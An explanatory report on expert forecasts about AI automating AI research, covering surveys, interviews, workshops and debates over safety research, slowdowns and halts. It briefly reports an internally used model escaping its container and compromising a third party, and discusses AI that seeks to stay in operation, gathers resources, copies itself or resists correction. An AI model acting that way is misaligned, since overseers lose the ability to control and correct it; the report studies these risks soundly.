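To fit that into two years, effective compute would have to grow 15³, or 3,375-fold, each year. If computing power still grew only 5-fold, algorithms would have to become 675 times as efficient every year. The true rates for 2018 to 2024 may have been different, but the example shows why nearly all of the extra progress would have to come from better methods. The participants also thought computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training, the work that improves a model after its main training run.

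| Median chance of six years' progress in two, before 2029 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 18% is therefore the superforecasters' figure. Bengio and colleagues report both starting figures, then write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, without saying which group they mean. A reader who took 18% as the estimate of everyone in the study would conclude that the experts had become slightly more doubtful.

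The superforecasters' two answers also suggest that they didn't expect the condition to be met. Someone who gave both median answers, 18% if AI outdoes researchers on such projects and 8% overall, could put the chance of AI outdoing them at no more than 8/18, or 44%. If the chance were any higher, that scenario alone would push the overall estimate above 8%.

The condition hardly changed the experts' forecasts. They may have expected AI to get that far anyway, or they may have thought that something other than finishing month-long projects holds AI research back. A stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, did change their forecasts. They then thought the threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

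Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant, citing interviews with AI researchers, wrote that novelty and open-ended planning seem important for speeding up AI research and that RE-Bench doesn't measure them well.

These medians come from 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR calls the results only suggestive and warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers when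 ranked, so it could move a lot if one expert changed their answer. The study is better evidence about which test results would change people's minds than about what AI researchers believe.

The two groups disagreed much more about how such an acceleration would affect the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of global energy use in one year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that and doubted that even AGI would overcome the physical obstacles to such rapid change.

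The AI Impacts medians imply a much lower probability over roughly the same period, but for a much bigger event. A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, followed by a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years, implies at least a 2% chance of that speed-up by 2029. An expert could easily hold both views, because the AI Impacts speed-up would have to affect technology as a whole, whereas the pilot study's threefold speed-up was in AI alone and didn't require HLMI first.

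### LEAP's questions about AI research

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has far more members than the pilot study. Its fourth round, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, covered AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the questions were meant to gather forecasts about the mechanism behind an explosion of AI capabilities. Apart from a question about a programming benchmark, the published highlights are about companies and data centers.

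| Median forecast by experts | Recent level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 top tech companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | about 7% | 7.8% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | – |

Panelists also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

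In these highlights, the panelists forecast things that an explosion might affect, not how much faster AI research will go or when AI will do most of it. The things they forecast could all change for other reasons. Some panelists attribute high valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. Companies might hire few beginners because AI does the beginners' work, because the economy is weak, or because they use contractors. An explosion could also begin without unusual growth in data centers if the gains came from better algorithms on existing machines.

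The median expert expected company value per employee to grow from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. That is about 7% a year, less than an investor would expect during an intelligence explosion, so the median expert was probably not counting on one by then. However, a burst bubble could hide an explosion's effect on company values, and a minority of experts may still expect an explosion.

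### How a fast explosion fits with a late date

The question about acceleration is about what happens after HLMI arrives, so a researcher can expect HLMI in 2085 and still give a 90% chance that technology will advance ten times faster within two years of it. Another could just as consistently expect HLMI in 2030 but little acceleration for decades afterward, because factories and slow experiments would limit the pace.

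The two answers are in some tension, because AI could speed up research long before it can do everything. Suppose HLMI is 40 years away at today's pace. If AI gives researchers no real help until the end, HLMI takes the full 40 years and the explosion comes after it. If AI makes AI research ten times faster from the halfway point, the second half takes two years instead of twenty, and HLMI arrives after 22 years. Two people who expect the same tenfold speedup can therefore give dates 18 years apart if they disagree about when it will begin.

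Someone who gives a late date and expects a fast explosion therefore probably thinks the hardest obstacles come first. Perhaps AI needs a new idea before it can do original research, and people will have to find that idea without much help from AI. A long wait could even make the explosion faster, since there would be more computers for the new AI to run on.

The late date for automating the AI researcher's job is consistent with this, but it came from a different group of respondents, and averages from separate groups can't show which views the same person holds. The spring 2026 round of LEAP doesn't settle this either, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's dates for AGI but no forecast of how much faster AI would improve afterward.

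The anonymized answers that AI Impacts published may allow a direct check of when researchers expect AI to start speeding up its own development, at least for respondents who answered both an intelligence explosion question and the HLMI question. If researchers expect the speedup to start well before HLMI, those who find an explosion likely should also give earlier dates for HLMI. If they expect it to start only around the time HLMI arrives, the two answers should be nearly unrelated.

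## What researchers say in interviews about automating AI research

An interviewer can ask a researcher who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance what she thinks would stop it, as well as recording the estimate as a survey would. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers questions of this kind in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Two smaller studies from 2024, with eight and five participants, show what researchers thought before AI agents became common.

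### Who the 25 were

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted. That response rate, about 14%, is close to that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The team found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Another eight had taken part in conference workshops on topics such as AI that writes code and self-improving models. The last ten came through recommendations and through contacts from the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, which trains newcomers to AI safety research and paid for the study. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

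Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at what the authors call a frontier company, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four more used to. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The study therefore has a much larger share of people who have worked at frontier companies than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does.

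Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions, with room for follow-ups. The subject was AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. The authors chose this loose definition to avoid leading participants toward one scenario. They decided against a stricter definition that required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Under the loose definition, one participant could be talking about a better coding assistant and another about AI that runs the whole laboratory.

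### How conversations became counts

To get numbers from interviews, researchers *code* the transcripts. They tag passages by the idea each one expresses, then count how many transcripts contain each tag. The first author devised the tags after doing the interviews and applied them alone. In many studies, a second person codes the same transcripts independently to show how often the two coders agree. Nobody did that here, and another coder might have produced different counts.

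The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classify participants for the charts that show overall positions. They gave it one transcript at a time, with the same instructions each time, and asked it to extract the relevant quotations and choose a category or report that the person had taken no clear position. The paper reports no comparison between Claude's choices and a human reader's.

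The counts are also easy to misread. Computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews, but the other 14 people didn't necessarily dismiss it. They may have run out of time or thought it too obvious to mention.

Twenty-five people chosen this way can't show how common an opinion is among AI researchers. Someone who has written a paper on recursive self-improvement is more likely than most to think it matters, whether as a believer or as a critic. A mass survey is much better at measuring how common opinions are, even with a low response rate, and it can test different wordings on random groups. The interviews can show the reasons for an opinion. Two people who both tick "unlikely" for an intelligence explosion would change their minds for different reasons if one expects a shortage of chips and the other thinks language models can't have original ideas.

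### Coding first, ideas later

Seventeen participants described much the same path to automated AI research, which the authors divide into three stages. In the first, AI tools speed up everyone's research, but people still have to check the work. In the second, AI handles parts of a project while people set the direction. In the third, AI runs complete research cycles without help. A professor in China expected companies at that point to try to remove people "by all means", because people would be slowing the work down.

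The line between faster research and collaboration is blurry. One company researcher's example of faster research was a tool that would multiply coding speed by five, and their example of collaboration was a tool that would make them three to five times as fast.

Researchers interviewed before this study also expected coding to be automated first. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their daily work. They spent much of their time writing and debugging code. Deciding what to investigate took little dedicated time, but six of the eight stressed its importance. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on tasks such as coding and debugging.

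The participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected AI agents that could turn a plain-language description into a finished experiment, which might automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% "pretty optimistic".

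The two optimists were closest to the truth about coding. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. That was less than two years into the five-year period. The figure covers code, not research as a whole. One of Owen's participants thought that writing the code yourself was part of understanding a new problem, so a researcher who hands it over could lose some insight.

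Owen found that the eight researchers mostly agreed on which problems are hard for AI. They named reliability, open-ended planning, the use of long documents and codebases, deep reasoning, and novelty. They had very different intuitions about when AI would overcome these problems.

In Field and colleagues' interviews a year later, 15 people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can already produce any number of ideas, and that the problem is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones in advance. The student argued that this might be hard for models because they tend to learn what is typical in their data,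 and the best ideas are exceptions.

One of the professors disagreed, arguing that much of AI research is a huge search through the settings that affect how a model trains and runs, and that a machine with enough computing power could keep searching without a break. The professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. If that is right, AI may not need good taste in ideas, as long as it has enough computing power to test a great many poor ones.

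### What might slow it down

Whether AI can do all that testing depends on computing power, the constraint that Field's participants raised most often. Some of the 11 who mentioned it saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth. Five people named data as a constraint. One company researcher said data "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement and could think of no other limit.

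Another company researcher said that progress can go no faster than people can work as long as they have to judge a model's answers, and that this limit disappears once the model can judge its own answers well enough.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives the most detailed estimates of what would happen next. It reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company where 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies the company's thinking by 900. The copies have their own computers to run on, but the computing power for experiments grows only at its usual rate.

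The researchers then estimated how long the company would need to make several years' worth of ordinary AI progress. The last column of the table divides the time that progress would ordinarily take by their estimate.

| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
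| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the highest estimate is far below 900. Most of the five gave the same reason, that experiments take time to run however fast the researchers think. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, as would happen if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need little compute and then had to wait for machines. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

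The range is wide partly because the researchers disagreed about how much effort AI companies waste today. Researcher 5 thought that experiments without any bugs would go 5% faster, while Researchers 3 and 4 thought they would go two to five times as fast. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and machines better ran from "doesn't matter very much" to a hundredfold.

Forethought recruited all five through its authors' professional networks, and considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also assumes full automation, so the answers are not evidence about whether or when it will happen.

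### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half to discuss automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants often talked past each other because they had different mental models of how automation would proceed.

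In the model that leads to an explosion, AI starts by making research perhaps 20% more productive. The resulting systems automate more of the work, and the gain grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. A second model begins the same way, but each new improvement takes more effort to find than the last, so progress levels off even as AI does more and more of the research.

Other participants thought in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

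1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

One of Owen's participants said that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Even if the agent worked instantly, the other 40% would remain, so the project could go at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. In this model, the work that AI can't do limits the speed-up, so a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

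In the workshop's last model, an expanding pie, AI takes over tasks, but researchers discover that further progress needs other kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but it still depends on humans.

In all four models, AI does a growing share of AI research in the early years, so growth in that share can't show which model is right. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will see the start of a feedback loop, while a skeptic will answer that AI has taken the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and that the remaining tasks are different.

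Failures are just as hard to interpret. In 2025, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Some experts thought this showed that the models lacked general intelligence. Others blamed clumsy software and expected developers to fix it soon.

Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. They still recommend collecting better evidence, some of which would help distinguish the models. The expanding pie model becomes more likely if people at AI companies keep moving into new kinds of research work, and the explosion model becomes more likely if they have less and less to do while measured progress speeds up. Toner and colleagues also count researchers' own impressions among the most valuable and most easily collected indicators, though they warn that these sometimes mislead.

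### Company researchers and academics

In Field and colleagues' study, researchers' opinions on how AI research could become automated often varied by type of employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

The study's first author reviewed it in August 2026 in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026). Field counted 21 participants who took a clear position, 12 of whom expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. This seems to conflict with the early 2025 survey, in which most respondents doubted that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence. But AI research is a narrower target, and most of the survey's respondents were academics.

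All the company researchers reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work and said that leadership encouraged them. Academics had often given the subject little thought. One PhD student said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture.

Participants offered three explanations for the divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see new systems, often months before outsiders do, that prove one objection after another wrong. The companies also answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

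If company researchers are more confident mainly because they have seen more, their forecasts deserve extra weight, but if they joined because they were already confident, their agreement with one another adds little. Former employees offer a rough test, since they know the companies from the inside and no longer have a job there to protect. The four in this study held mixed views about the path, which is slight evidence that inside knowledge doesn't fully explain the confidence. But four people is a small sample, and some may have left because they had doubts.

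The divide between academic and company researchers has exceptions. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work was more confident than many company researchers would be. One company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working.

Views may also differ by country. Participants who knew the Chinese AI community described widespread skepticism about an intelligence explosion, and the professor in China said companies there were focused on applications and profit. Field and colleagues treat this difference as speculative because they had few international participants.

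### Why 20 of the 25 were worried

Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. After a long conversation about this risk, the interviewer asked how worried they were about it compared with others, but didn't have them rank a list of dangers. Asking this way probably made the risk seem more pressing than it would have in a general survey.

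In 18 transcripts, interviewees worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, because the dangers they feared from more capable AI, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, would arrive sooner. In 17, they worried that institutions, or human understanding in general, would fall too far behind. Six mentioned power concentrating in whichever company or country automated AI research first, and six mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance.

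Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed expressed doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 were worried, at least 11 must have been both worried and doubtful. The two views are compatible, because if AI research became three times as fast and then stayed at that speed, governments would still have only a third of the time to respond to each new capability.

Few participants rejected recursive self-improvement outright. The paper mentions two who clearly dismissed it, but elsewhere says that all but one accepted the possibility.

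### Keeping the best models inside

Many participants expected companies to keep AI that is good at AI research for themselves, though the figures differ between the paper's abstract and its main text. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. According to the main text, of the 20 people with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers.

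The paper doesn't explain the difference. Adding the mixed answers to the ten gives 16, one short of 17. The abstract's figure probably comes from a broader reading of the transcripts, since "increasingly reserved" could describe someone who expects companies to sell a weaker model and keep the best one. Field's review repeats the split from the main text, so ten out of 20 is the safer figure to quote.

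The most common argument for keeping such a model secret, made in 12 transcripts, was that releasing it would help the company's competitors. In ten transcripts, interviewees raised the concern that serving customers would use up scarce computing power. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, in which case renting that computing out to the public would be a poor use of it.

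The main argument on the other side, also in ten transcripts, was about money. A startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies must raise billions of dollars a year and investors want to see growing revenue. The possibility that governments might step in came up in seven transcripts.

A PhD student described a compromise in which a company trains a large model, keeps it internal, and uses it to train cheaper models to sell. This would satisfy investors while hiding the company's real progress from everyone else. Models can also do harm without being released. Field writes that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was using only internally broke out of its container and compromised a third party.

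### Red lines or transparency

The interviewer also asked about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from AI developers or governments if crossed. One example, from a statement by scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

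One problem is defining the limit. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. A score on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could reach it without an intelligence explosion following. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to say when it has begun because AI already helps build AI.

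Enforcement is another problem. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and others thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, since a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Still, a crude rule has the advantage that everyone can see what it is, even if it may fit badly. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

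Several skeptics preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how much of a company's research AI is doing, but it is less clear how many participants shared that preference. Field and colleagues counted five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. They also write in their abstract that almost all participants favored transparency measures, and Field writes in a review that participants "universally agreed" on the need for visibility, but neither statement comes with a count. All three statements could be true, because a person can want both transparency and fixed limits.

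Toner and colleagues report that participants in the Georgetown workshop generally supported transparency but disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory and whether the public should see the results. Some participants who had worked in government said that AI companies were already willing to share information informally and that strict legal duties could make them more guarded.

The choice between the two policies may be less stark than it appears in the interviews, because a government can't respond to a company crossing a red line unless it has some way of finding out.

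### Which milestones had already passed

Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, and 22 transcripts contain an answer. Eight of those mention progress in coding, the most common kind of milestone. The professor in China named a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rebuild most of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training AI.

Several people pointed to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. One company researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. That would take 20 months, until roughly the spring of 2027, when the forecast can be checked.

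Other milestones involved judging or proposing research ideas. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research proposals, including in areas they hadn't trained on. A PhD student would be impressed if AI proposed a new way to improve models after their main training and showed that it worked at a large scale. One company researcher was watching for a more worrying milestone, when people no longer understand how a model works at all.

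A researcher at a nonprofit said that the most useful step would be to measure directly how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. METR has since attempted this at Anthropic, which commissioned the work. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have improved in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with development, though with substantial uncertainty. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate.

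Field's August 2026 review gives three examples of milestones AI had already passed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Sakana had built an "AI Scientist" that ran experiments and wrote papers, some of which passed peer review at workshops. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had set up an agent that edits training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again.

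The olympiad result is weak evidence of change since the interviews, because one participant was already citing it in 2025. The other two are closer to what participants had in mind. Karpathy's agent in particular is a small version of the endless search that the professor described. It keeps a change if the model improves, so it can make progress without identifying good ideas beforehand. The review doesn't cover whether AI had also passed the milestones for judging ideas, which many participants expected to be harder.

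## Whether safety work should come before more capable AI

Most of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed considered the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk. People who agree about that can still disagree about what to do, and discussions often conflate three questions: whether safety research deserves more effort, whether AI progress should be slower, and whether work on more capable systems should stop until someone has shown that those systems will be safe.

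Supporting more safety research, slower AI progress or a halt doesn't commit a researcher to supporting the others. A researcher might want twice as many people working on safety but no change in the speed of progress. Another might want a halt because they think safety research is hopeless, and see little point in funding more of it. In the surveys that asked about these separately, about 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, 35% wanted slower progress and no more than about 30% wanted a halt.

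### How much effort safety research should get

AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Of the 1,329 people who answered in 2023, 34% said "much more", 36% said "more", 22% said "about the same" and 8% chose one of the two lower options. In total, 70% wanted it to be a higher priority, compared with 69% in 2022 and just under half in 2016.

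Most of that rise had already happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, about two-thirds of whom wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years closer, while support for more safety research changed by one point. Whatever changed researchers' forecasts that year seems to have had little effect on their views on safety research.

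The trend is more impressive than it looks because the question asks respondents to compare with "now". Safety research was a much larger field in 2023 than in 2016, so a person with a fixed idea of the right amount should have moved toward answering "about the same". Respondents as a group instead moved toward wanting more.

AI Impacts defines AI safety research very broadly, as any research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI. Its examples include research on long-term threats to human existence, on bias in AI models, and on policies to maximize the public benefits of AI. A researcher who cares only about unfair hiring software and one who fears extinction can both answer "much more" while wanting to fund entirely different projects.

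The question also covers only what "society" should do, not what respondents or their employers would give up, and few people oppose more safety when it appears to require no sacrifice. Zhang and colleagues did ask about personal sacrifice, but on another subject. If their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. AI Impacts asked nothing similar about safety research, so its 70% probably includes many people whose support would weaken if the money came out of their own budget.

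Most of Zhang and colleagues' respondents also agreed that machine learning institutions should review papers for possible harms before publication, although this safety check would come after the research was finished.

### Russell's statement of the alignment problem

AI Impacts addresses the dangers of very capable AI more directly with a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that human values are hard to write down, so the goal that people give a machine may leave out something they care about. If the goal includes only some of the variables that an outcome depends on, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that helps even slightly. For example, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is to reach the airport quickly has no reason to avoid making its passenger sick or hitting pedestrians. Russell adds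 that a capable enough system will try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

| Question about Russell's argument, 2023 | Higher | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 54% very important or among the most important | 32% moderately important | 14% not real or not important |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 57% harder | 30% as hard | 13% easier |
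| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems? | 31% more valuable | 39% as valuable | 30% less valuable |

A majority of respondents to the AI Impacts survey called the alignment problem very important, and a majority called it harder than other problems, but respondents split evenly on whether it is more valuable to work on today than other problems. That last question is the closest in the survey to whether alignment should come first within AI research, and fewer than a third of respondents gave an answer close to yes.

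The answers can be consistent in a few ways. A researcher may think the problem is very important but that nobody can make progress on it until the dangerous systems are closer to existing. She may think it is too hard to be a good use of a career. Or she may rate it as highly as several other important problems, in which case "as valuable" is a high rating.

Opinion on this point has changed a lot since the 2016 survey, in which 63% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem less valuable than work on other problems and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Many researchers may have been waiting for something to work on. In 2016 much of the work was theory, but by 2023 they could run experiments on language models that sometimes did what their developers didn't want. Earlier predicted dates for HLMI could also explain the shift, and the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

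### How fast AI should advance

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 675 respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
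| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 38% of respondents wanted faster AI progress and 35% wanted slower progress. With 675 answers, the margin of error on that gap is about six points, so the survey doesn't show which group is larger in the field as a whole. The median respondent wanted no change.

The groups that wanted faster and slower AI progress differed more in how much change they wanted than in size. People who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by more than three to one, and most of the people who favored slowing down wanted it only somewhat slower. The scale had no option for stopping.

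If 70% of researchers want more safety research and 65% don't want slower progress, at least 35% must hold both views. This is an estimate for the field, not a count of individuals, because different random groups answered the two questions. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence of support for a slowdown, since it includes people who don't want one.

"Current speed" meant the speed of October 2023. If AI progress has sped up since, a respondent who was content with the speed then could want a slowdown today without having changed her mind, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers want now.

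A somewhat later survey seems to point the other way. In a University College London poll that O'Donovan and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024, four in ten of the 4,260 respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). This result is compatible with the 2023 one because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme, which people can reject even if they like the current speed or want AI to go somewhat faster. If anything, 29% is high for so strong a phrase, nearly twice the share that chose "much faster" in the AI Impacts survey. The poll also ended before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

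### Whether to halt until AI can be controlled

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for its March 2025 panel report. About 70% of respondents disagreed that research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be halted until full safety and control mechanisms exist.

The survey had 475 respondents, but probably fewer answered the question behind this figure, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The chapter on ethics and safety doesn't say how many people answered, but its percentages, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 respondents. If a similarly small group answered the AGI questions, the 70% describes people with a particular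 interest in AGI, who might be keener to build it than their colleagues are, or more afraid of it.

The word "full" also matters, because nobody has full control of a hospital or a chemical plant. A researcher could oppose waiting for full control of AI but favor a halt until a system passes a demanding but achievable test, so the share who would reject every conditional halt is lower than 70%. The red lines that divided Field and colleagues' interviewees are conditional halts of this narrower kind.

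Researchers who answer "no" may also think that a halt would be good but couldn't be enforced. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a survey of AI researchers in which a notable minority wanted to halt AGI research until methods for full control existed. The majority either didn't support a halt or thought it unenforceable. A treaty with reliable inspections would win over people who object only to enforceability, but not people who think a halt is a bad idea in itself.

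Many respondents who opposed a halt still cared about risk. Van der Weij notes that 77% of the AAAI respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, which 23% preferred. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them chose the safer goal and still opposed the halt. The two answers are compatible because researchers can aim for acceptably safe systems without first stopping their work. Among those who answered the ethics and safety questions, 72% backed technical research to address AI safety and 61% backed regulation. Some wrote in to ask for legal accountability and enforceable standards, while others thought regulation would fail because people already ignore existing standards.

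Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That figure combines two answers, one of which AI Impacts didn't offer in its 2023 survey, so it can't be compared directly with the 35% from that year.

### What a signature counts

Open letters have drawn far more attention than any of these questions. Unlike a survey, an open letter records only the people who agree with it. Someone who did not sign may oppose the text, may never have seen it, or may support it but not want to upset an employer.

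The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is the stricter of the two best-known recent examples. Its signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the signers want to suspend the development of AGI, but the sentence it quotes from the statement is about superintelligence. A signer could accept companies building AI that matches skilled professionals and still want them to stop there.

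Both conditions concern opinion, so checking whether they had been met would mean measuring it. A rough baseline already exists for public opinion. In a poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until it is proven safe or banned. Scientific opinion could be measured by surveying researchers, though such surveys have problems with wording and non-response. The statement also doesn't specify what share of which scientists would make a consensus. When asked about Russell's argument in 2023, 14% of AI researchers saw no important problem, and some of them might call almost any system safe.

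In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, AI company employees ask the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political means of controlling the speed of automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these means as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary, and reports an observer's view that many of the signers don't want a pause. A researcher who chose "somewhat faster" in 2023 could sign the statement without contradicting that answer.

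The personal comments on the statement express a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. It would therefore be inaccurate to count both as supporters of a slowdown.

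The 1,171 signatures would be 59% of a workforce of 2,000 and 6% of a workforce of 20,000. Signing also carried more risk at some employers than at others. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had already said the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the statement, so employees there who signed were agreeing with him.

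The list still adds to the surveys, because people at the top companies are scarce in every large sample. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic signed the claim that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Their signatures are good evidence that some senior people with first-hand knowledge of the technology share this worry, but they don't show whether those people are typical.

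### The case for putting safety first

People who want safety work to come first usually argue that some failures allow no second attempt. Engineers normally build something, watch it fail and fix it. That method may not work for a system that can outwit its operators, because if it turns out to have the wrong goal, they may not be able to correct it.

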